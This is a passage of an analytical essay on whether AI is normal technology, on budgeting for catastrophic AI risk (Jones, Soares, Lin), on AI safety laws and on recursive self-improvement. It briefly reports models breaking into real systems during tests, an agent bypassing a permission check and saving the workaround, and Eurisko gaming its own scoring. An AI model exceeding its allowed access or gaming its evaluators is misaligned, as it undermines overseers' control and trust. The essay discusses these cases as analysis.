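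Narayanan replies that being able to do a task is different from doing it reliably. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, succeeds 70% of the time. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably, the company has to check all its work. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

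Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the debate itself in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They trace it to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion. But I. J. Good described self-improving machines in 1965, and an idea's origin is poor evidence about whether it is true.

| | Normal technology | Break with the past |
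|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Takes decades, as with electricity | Fast once AI can do whole jobs |
| Economic growth | Gradual gains | Possibly ten times today's rate |
| Work | People increasingly specify and supervise what AI does | Eventually no task that people do better |
| Human control | People keep it, through audits, monitoring and limits on access | People could lose it for good |

The growth figure comes from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argued that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they did not think anyone should be confident of it. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

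People who expect AI to change the history of life disagree about when it will happen. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo saw an over 50% chance that an explosion in capability would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even a 20% chance is enough to support the Asilomar principle's claim that advanced AI "could" be a profound change.

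### Evidence that fits both views

OpenAI announced in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that 1.2 billion people use its products every week, roughly one in seven people in the world. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT took about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, which they read as a sharp slowdown. The slowdown did not last, since OpenAI reported 800 million users a month later. But they also warned against counting users at all, because someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who works with AI all day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

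Unemployment is no better a test. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) reports a U.S. unemployment rate of 4.0% in November 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. These figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now. They are hardly evidence against Kokotajlo's view, in which the great change comes after AI overtakes human experts, or Erdil's, in which it may take another fourteen years.

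Studies disagree about how AI has affected young workers' employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring, which had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Even the worst of these results would be consistent with AI being a normal technology, since ordinary machines have closed whole trades to beginners.

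Narayanan cites translators, whose numbers he says are roughly stable although AI was close to matching them almost a decade ago, but his 2025 essay with Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. He also cites bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived because banks opened more branches. That is true, but the number of American tellers has fallen a long way since customers moved to banking by phone. Cash machines had taken over only part of the job, and phones took over most of the rest, so the example supports Narayanan only as long as AI leaves an important part of each job undone.

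### Evidence that separates them

Spending is a better measure of use than the number of users. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times its revenue a year earlier (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, its annual sales would equal roughly 0.2% of American national income. That is still small, but electricity did not grow twelvefold in a year, and a few more years of even much slower growth would be hard to reconcile with the view that adoption will take decades.

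Mathematicians have also adopted AI quickly. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Mathematicians can use it without permits, factories or patients. Medicine needs all three, and Narayanan points out that testing a new treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also ask how regulators could make drug testing faster. The evidence so far supports their expectation in medicine, but not in every profession.

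Evidence from software is mixed. Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that each Anthropic engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code as in 2024. But Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. He believes AI is not reducing the rest, which includes deciding what to build and making sure it works. However, Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries, a kind of checking that used to take experts years.

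Hurricane forecasting challenges the claim that people with AI will keep up with AI alone. Narayanan used weather to illustrate natural limits, since chaos makes a precise forecast a year ahead impossible, and he argued that people are already close to such limits in a surprising number of tasks. But shorter-range forecasts had plenty of room to improve. Google DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it, yet *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September the model alone had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than their official forecasts. Part of one season is a small sample, but if the result lasts, predicting hurricane tracks will join chess as a task in which people do best to defer to the machine.

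The 2025 prediction has narrowly held so far for forecasting world events. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters led the best AI systems by 20 points per question in comparisons run by the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, AI performance should now level off near theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people whose AI systems were reportedly beating prediction markets and the stock market by about 25%. Its author believes them, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

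The evidence on control is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their guide says that keeping AI under control without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The failure was partly an engineering mistake of the kind that limits on access are meant to prevent, but the models also discounted signs that the systems were real. None of these cases came close to a permanent loss of control, but a company that specialises in safety had failed to keep its models contained.

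The two sides also disagree about 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* team that the year would be much like 2025. Kokotajlo told Patel that he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the robots arrive and little else changes, Kokotajlo will have been wrong, but that won't show whether Erdil or Narayanan is right about 2040.

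## How much planning is "commensurate" with a catastrophic risk?

People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will transform the world still have to decide how much to spend now on preventing disasters. Principle 21, Risks, requires effort "commensurate" with a risk's expected impact, which is its size multiplied by its probability. If a system could go wrong in several ways, planners add the products together. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of killing 100 people and a 0.1% chance of killing a million. Its expected toll is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 deaths. Nearly all of that comes from the much less likely accident, which is a good reason for the principle to single out catastrophic and existential risks.

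*Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, March 2017) collected reactions to the principle. Roman Yampolskiy argued that even a small probability of extinction matters enormously when multiplied by the number of people it would affect. Bart Selman was sure only that the probability was not zero, but thought that was enough for part of the field to take the danger seriously.

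### When the stakes overwhelm the formula

Patrick Lin, the philosopher who found "commensurate" unclear, saw a problem with this reasoning. He imagined a disaster that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. If it would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll is 80 deaths. Road crashes kill more than a million people every year, so by this measure the disaster would deserve far less attention than road safety.

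The result changes greatly if planners also count people not yet born. Nick Bostrom has used a figure of 10^16 future people, which assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century. A one-in-100-million chance of losing them all amounts to 100 million expected deaths. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when judging safety rules. At that price, removing the risk would be worth $800 million if only living people count, while removing the same risk would be worth $1 quadrillion if future people count too. The second figure is more than eight years of the world's entire output.

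Lin said that numbers of this size "break the formula every time". If 10^16 lives are at stake, a story with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true still has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. Anybody can invent such stories, and some will support opposite actions. Slowing AI down might prevent a takeover by machines, or it might deprive humanity of a machine that could have stopped an asteroid. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so nobody can tell which story should guide the decision.

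A planner could avoid this problem by ignoring any probability below some cut-off. But a 1% risk of extinction could consist of a million separate routes to disaster, each with a probability of one in 100 million, and a planner who ignored every route would ignore the whole risk. Another option is to count only people who already exist. That keeps the answer at 80 deaths, but it also implies that a planner can disregard the harm from burying nuclear waste that will leak in 300 years.

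Yampolskiy and Selman both argued from a probability that was merely small or not zero, which left them open to Lin's objection. Most estimates of AI risk are much higher than Lin's example. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Five percent of 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Those estimates are guesses, but even if 5% is fifty times too high, the expected number of deaths is still 8 million. The formula fails only if the true probability is tiny, and we can't use the formula to find out whether it is.

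Lin also doubted that adding up harms and benefits is always the right way to judge an action. He told Conn, when discussing other principles on the list, that this method could justify severely harming a few people to make a larger group happier. The same worry applies to principle 21. A company that imposes a one-in-100-million chance of death on everyone alive causes 80 expected deaths, and so does an employer who knowingly sends 80 miners into a collapsing shaft. The principle would require equal effort to prevent both, although most people would think the employer acted much worse.

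### Effort should go where it helps

Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of very capable AI. He objected to the word "commensurate" for a different reason. He thought attention should be proportional to how useful it would be rather than to the size of the risk.

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on two dangers, one with an expected toll of 1 million deaths and the other with an expected toll of 10,000. Nobody knows much about preventing the larger one, so spending all the money on it would reduce its probability by a thousandth and save an expected 1,000 lives. Spending it all on the smaller danger would halve that danger's probability and save an expected 5,000. Following Principle 21 literally would mean dividing the money 100 to 1 in favour of the larger danger. If results rise in proportion to spending,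 that would save about 1,040 lives, roughly a fifth of the 5,000 the government could have saved.

The best way to divide the money can change as planners spend it. If the easy measures against the smaller danger are complete and the next $100 million would save only 500 lives there, that money should go to the larger danger. Planners should therefore consider what the next dollar would achieve, which depends only partly on the size of the risk.

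Soares's rule could justify neglect if applied too simply. A government might decide that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and so spend nothing on the problem. But people often have to fund research to learn whether a danger is preventable, and if the research fails, they can still decline to build the dangerous thing. Soares believed that people should avoid actions that carry an appreciable existential risk, and that many methods of building superhuman AI, including the usual ones, carry such a risk. He noted that the principle includes neither claim.

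Soares proposed a replacement with "more teeth". In it, he described machines that match or exceed people at learning and planning across many real-world domains as an enormous global accident risk if mishandled, and concluded that developing them requires extraordinary care. He also called for strong, trusting relations between groups of AI researchers, so that none would feel pressure to rush or neglect safety. His version is clearer about what could go wrong, but it would probably have failed the 90% vote. Dan Weld was happy to endorse the official text but was still uneasy, because he thought it implied that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. Soares's version would have required him to endorse that claim explicitly. It also covers only accidents, while the official text includes deliberate misuse.

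Weld wanted people to apply the principle to much simpler systems too, such as the trading program that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. A planner who followed him would rank systems by what they can do without a person's approval, so the trading program would come before the more intelligent AlphaGo. Weld also wanted more research into systems that can explain themselves, so that a doctor can ask a medical program why it made a recommendation. This research would also pass Soares's test, because it would be useful immediately and people would need it before trusting any more general machine.

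### Jones's calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to turn this reasoning into a budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the $10 million that American agencies assign to a life, which measures what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

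He then multiplies by the probability. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000. If people spread that payment over 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, they would pay between 5% and 10% of their income each year. The calculation leaves out future generations, so Lin's problem with 10^16 people does not arise.

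But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and no one knows how to do that. Jones therefore adds the effectiveness of spending, which is Soares's missing factor. His simplest formula is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here *s* is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the probability of extinction. The effectiveness, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, *v*, is measured in years of consumption. It is about 180, because that life is valued at $10 million and an average American consumes $56,000 a year. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

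Jones's fuller model allows for diminishing returns. In its baseline, the danger arrives after ten years with a probability of 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. The model's answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

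| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| A life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable at any price | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

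But the 15.8% does not fit Jones's other numbers. A person who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000 in total. This lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model leads to spending more than the benefit is worth because it measures the benefit in years of income but counts only one of the ten years of spending.

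Counting all ten years has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% is then the right answer for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% is right for a risk of 5%. For the baseline risk of 1%, the answer becomes zero, which is what Jones found for a risk of 0.1%. The simple formula has the same fault, so its 1.8% should be about 0.2% for a danger ten years away. Jones's case for very large spending therefore holds at the median answers in the researchers' survey, but not at his own baseline.

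The most important assumption is then how much risk the money would remove. A year of American GDP is about $30 trillion, and Jones had no evidence that it would take that much to remove half of the removable risk. If a tenth of that were enough, a 1% risk would justify spending about 2% of GDP a year, even with all ten years counted. If a hundredth were enough, the best level of spending would be about 0.5% of GDP a year, because that would remove nearly all the removable risk. A planner who is certain that the risk is 1% could therefore defend any budget from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

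Jones supports his result with a comparison to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it infected. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP in one year as they limited their activity to avoid it, though he concedes that no one thinks 4% was the ideal amount. The two cases also differ in that people who stayed at home in 2020 knew they were avoiding infection, whereas nobody can be sure that a given piece of AI research lowers the risk of extinction at all.

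Growiec and Prettner's economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives even larger numbers. They found that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, even at the low risk estimates they attribute to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI doom. The model assumes that AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year, so extinction would destroy a much richer future than Jones assumes. It also assumes that the payment would remove the risk completely. The 10% figure therefore measures the value of eliminating the risk, and a government would need some idea of its chances of doing so before using the figure to set a budget.

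*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, would harm people, when it might have reasons to help them. This is a fair objection to treating the probability of misalignment as the probability of disaster. But it affects only part of Jones's case, because he also worries that people who want to do harm might use AI to design a virus worse than smallpox.

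### What people actually spend

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, lists what the main donors gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though many are best guesses and some count the same money twice.

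Most of this money comes from a few funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, expected to give about $250 million. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so part of the world's AI safety funding now depends on the success of a company whose products contribute to the risk.

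Governments have contributed less. Britain launched what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. In 2024 Canada promised its own institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and the American institute received about $10 million. AI companies also employ safety researchers but do not publish comparable budgets, so nobody knows the total. If companies and governments together spent nine times as much as donors, the total for 2026 would be $18 billion, or about 0.06% of American GDP.

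Spending on AI itself is far larger. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle made $556.9 billion of capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Reuters analysis summarised in Ghosts in the Machine's *Big Tech Spent $557BN. It Made $543BN* (2026). At that rate, these five companies invest about $400 for every dollar that donors give to AI safety. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports an estimate that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways or electrification took. Somebody who accepted a 5% risk and the rest of Jones's baseline would want to spend more than twice that 3.6% on safety.

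The 400-to-1 ratio exaggerates the neglect, because data centres mostly serve customers and safety research doesn't need infrastructure on that scale. A comparison with research budgets would be fairer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, over four years, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Such shares are hard to check, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

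Safety research also takes computing power away from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. In the starting scenario, safety gets 5% of the chips, a figure Gan assumed rather than measured, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving chips from customers to safety reduces that chance to 51%. When the starting chance is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. Like Jones's results, these depend on an assumption about how effective safety research is. Gan also finds, more usefully, that a company should do much of its safety research early, because what it learns then reduces every later danger.

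Competition makes it harder for companies to spend the right amount on safety. A company that releases an unsafe model collects all the revenue while people everywhere bear the risk, so even a well-informed company will tend to spend less than the world would want. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

### How laws define a catastrophe

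California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk in victims and dollars rather than expected impact, on which economists have not agreed. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

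The threshold of 50 people isn't based on any theory. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Either number is far below the millions of deaths that "catastrophic" suggests in debates about AI. A low threshold is sensible in a law about planning, because precautions against a release that would kill 60 people may also prevent one that would kill 60 million. But the law sets no higher threshold. A company has the same duties whether its model might injure 51 people or exterminate humanity, so the effort the law requires does not grow with the expected impact.

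The threshold of 50 applies to the worst case, not the average. Lin's imaginary disaster meets it because it would affect everybody, not because its expected toll is 80. The disaster would probably still fall outside the law, because a one-in-100-million chance is hardly "material". That word is mainly what excludes tiny probabilities, and the law gives no figure for it.

Weld's example also falls outside the law. Knight Capital would have needed nearly an hour longer to lose $1 billion, and its program was not a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The main duties apply only to companies that develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of these companies at about five to eight. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer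 that finds a more efficient method could train an equally dangerous model and stay below the threshold. The law therefore requires a state agency to review the definition every year from 2027.

A company covered by the law must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, and how it checks them before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, protection against theft of the model, and the possibility that a model will evade oversight within the company. The company must send the state a summary of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

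New York copied California's definition in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in places. Companies must describe their plans "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours, file a statement naming their main owners, and pay for the office that supervises them. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $8 million an hour, so the fines alone are unlikely to change a large company's behavior.

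Both laws include a sentence that closely resembles principle 21. The legislators wrote that safety will partly depend on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The sentence is among their reasons for passing the laws and imposes no duty. It refers to the scale of a risk but not its probability, which is one of the readings Lin warned about.

The European Union's definition of risk is closer to the Asilomar wording. Its AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The Act does not set a number of deaths, but regulates "systemic" risks, which are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and could do serious harm across society. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more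 than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains safety rules that companies can follow to show that they comply. Under the code, every such company must examine the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The code also requires a form of planning that the American laws leave optional. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define measurable levels of risk in advance, based on what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. They then estimate each model's risks and should release it only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. Setting the levels in advance makes it harder for a company to loosen its standards just before a launch.

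| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same | No number |
| Training calculations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Generally over 10^25 |
| Role of probability | Risk must be "foreseeable and material" | Same | Part of the definition of risk |
| Who chooses the acceptable risk | The company | The company | The company, in advance |

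A company does not have to calculate an expected impact in any of the three places. It tests what a model can do, because finding out whether a model gives good advice on making a virus is much easier than estimating the chance that somebody will follow the advice. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by forbidding companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A company could conclude that its new model had a 1% chance of killing everyone, which is 80 million expected deaths. SB 1047's successor, SB 53, would not forbid the release if the company's framework allowed it and the company published an honest summary of the risk.

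## What is recursive self-improvement, and are AI companies doing it now?

Principle 22 applies to AI designed to keep improving itself or to copy itself, whereas California's law and the European code select models mainly by the computing power used to train them. No important system of the kind Principle 22 describes existed in 2017. Whether one exists now depends partly on what counts as self-improvement, and companies, academics and critics disagree about that.

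### Good's argument

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He concluded that it could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his two-sentence argument in full.

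The premises do support the claim about better machines. If people designed the first such machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But the explosion needs the extra premise that the improvement repeats without fading. If each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, after fifty generations the latest machine is about 117 times as good as the first. If the improvement is instead 10% in the first generation, 5% in the next, and keeps halving, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

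The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in 2010, that a gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's two sentences give no reason to believe this, and it could be false if new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Good also assumed more than he needed to. To start the process, a machine only has to surpass people at designing AI, not at everything. A system that was worse than people at writing poems and running a kitchen might still be able to do this.

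### From seed AI to a company's research loop

In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "seed AI", a program that understands its own code well enough to rewrite it. The program could begin well below human ability, but each rewrite would make it a better programmer, so the next rewrite would be better too.

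Most programs that improve are not capable of recursive self-improvement. A chess program that learns from its games gets better at chess without getting better at learning. An optimising compiler, which turns a programmer's code into fast instructions for a computer, can compile its own code to produce a faster version of itself. But the faster version makes the same improvements to code, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

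Eurisko, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in the 1970s, came closer. It worked by rules of thumb and could also revise the rules it used for inventing new rules. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. But its scoring system had a flaw. Eurisko scored each rule by how useful it had been, and one rule reached nearly the top score without improving the program, by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful rules.

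Modern AI models cannot rewrite themselves the way a seed AI would. Most of what a language model can do is stored in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody, including the model, understands those numbers well enough to rewrite them by hand. A model can, however, improve the process that produces the next model by writing training software, preparing data, running experiments and looking for faults. The company then leaves the original model unchanged and trains a successor, which takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power.

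For now, people also take part at every stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides model development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing and interpreting experiments. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. By 2026, its AI agents could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, but people still set the goals.

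Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does so with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks in the same article that a form of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic uses a stricter definition, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, and in June it wrote "We are not there yet".

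### Three kinds of improvement

The strict and loose definitions differ in how much of the work people still do, but neither addresses what the AI changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a September 2026 survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of improvement on that basis.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local improvement | One piece of work | A coding agent fixes its own mistake, then keeps no record of it |
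| Persistent adaptation | The system's later behaviour | The agent saves the fix as a skill and uses it next week |
| Recursive development | The way the system produces or chooses future improvements | The agent rewrites the test that decides which skills to save |

In the survey's notation, *S*ₜ is the state of a system after *t* rounds, including its memory, its tools and the numbers inside its model. In each round an updater, *U*, proposes possible changes, and an evaluator, *J*, guides the choice among them. The chosen change turns *S*ₜ into *S*ₜ₊₁. In persistent adaptation *S* changes while *U* and *J* stay the same. In recursive development *U* or *J* changes as well, so the next round may involve different proposals or different standards for judging them. Recursive development need not be powerful, since Eurisko could do it in 1981.

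The difference matters for safety because mistakes can last. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that each bypass a permission check. One keeps nothing from the episode, while the other earns a high score for finishing the task and saves the workaround as a skill. A later model trained on that agent's work may learn it too. If the evaluator rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken rules, it will keep selecting such changes.

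A third question is how much of the loop runs without people, which the survey calls loop closure. A loop is fully closed if the system sets its own tasks, gets feedback, and proposes, selects and makes changes. Loop closure is separate from how important the changes are. A program that tunes its own settings overnight runs a closed loop but makes only modest changes, while a company that uses AI to redesign its training methods may need a person to approve each step, even though the changes are important.

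At Anthropic, AI already does part of the proposing and judging. Claude writes most of the code, and another copy of Claude checks every proposed change for faults before the company accepts it. Anthropic estimated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Anthropic is therefore doing recursive self-improvement under the survey's broad definition, though not under Anthropic's own. The survey's definition only requires an AI system to contribute to improving the mechanisms that govern its future abilities.

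Policy researchers are looking for a more practical dividing line. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced a project in August with an $875,000 grant. Its partner is the Future of Life Institute, which published principle 22 nine years earlier without defining recursive self-improvement. In Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because a model's abilities alone don't determine whether it is part of a self-improvement loop. A model that a bank uses to update old software is an ordinary product, but the same model becomes part of such a loop when its developer puts it in charge of training experiments.

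### Which "self" improves?

Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of AI, doubts that "self" is the right word. In today's loop, engineers help one version of Claude work on another, using chips that a different company designed, so no model is improving itself. The "self" could instead mean the whole company, but then the process is much less new, since chip makers have used computers to design better computers for decades.

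The term "self-improvement" fits best if the "self" is a line of models, with each generation helping to make the next. Humans would do a shrinking share of the work, which would be new. Intel's computers helped design its chips, but they never decided what the next chip should do, and progress would have stopped without the engineers. A rapidly improving series of models could escape human control whether or not anybody regards them as one system.

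In his stronger objection, Salvaggio quotes a technical paper's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Such signals are easy to find in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers use them in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful ways of working more likely. Salvaggio argues that progress on checkable tasks does not show that models are gaining the other abilities needed to improve AI, such as recognising that a line of research has failed. He thinks a closed loop without those abilities would resemble a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker.

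He is right that the conclusion does not follow automatically, but much AI research can be checked. An engineer trying to make a training program run faster can time it, and one trying to reduce a model's errors can count them. So the practical question is how much of the work can be scored reliably, and how well AI does the rest.

### How much of the work does AI do?

The most quoted measure is the share of new code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025, before the company launched its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

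The 80% figure is the more cautious count because it covers only lines in finished software, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The volume of code is a poorer guide because it doesn't measure quality. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but wrote that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

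Engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are not much more reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they could without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a safety researcher argued that a real fourfold gain would mean much faster AI progress than he had expected. People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust such polls.

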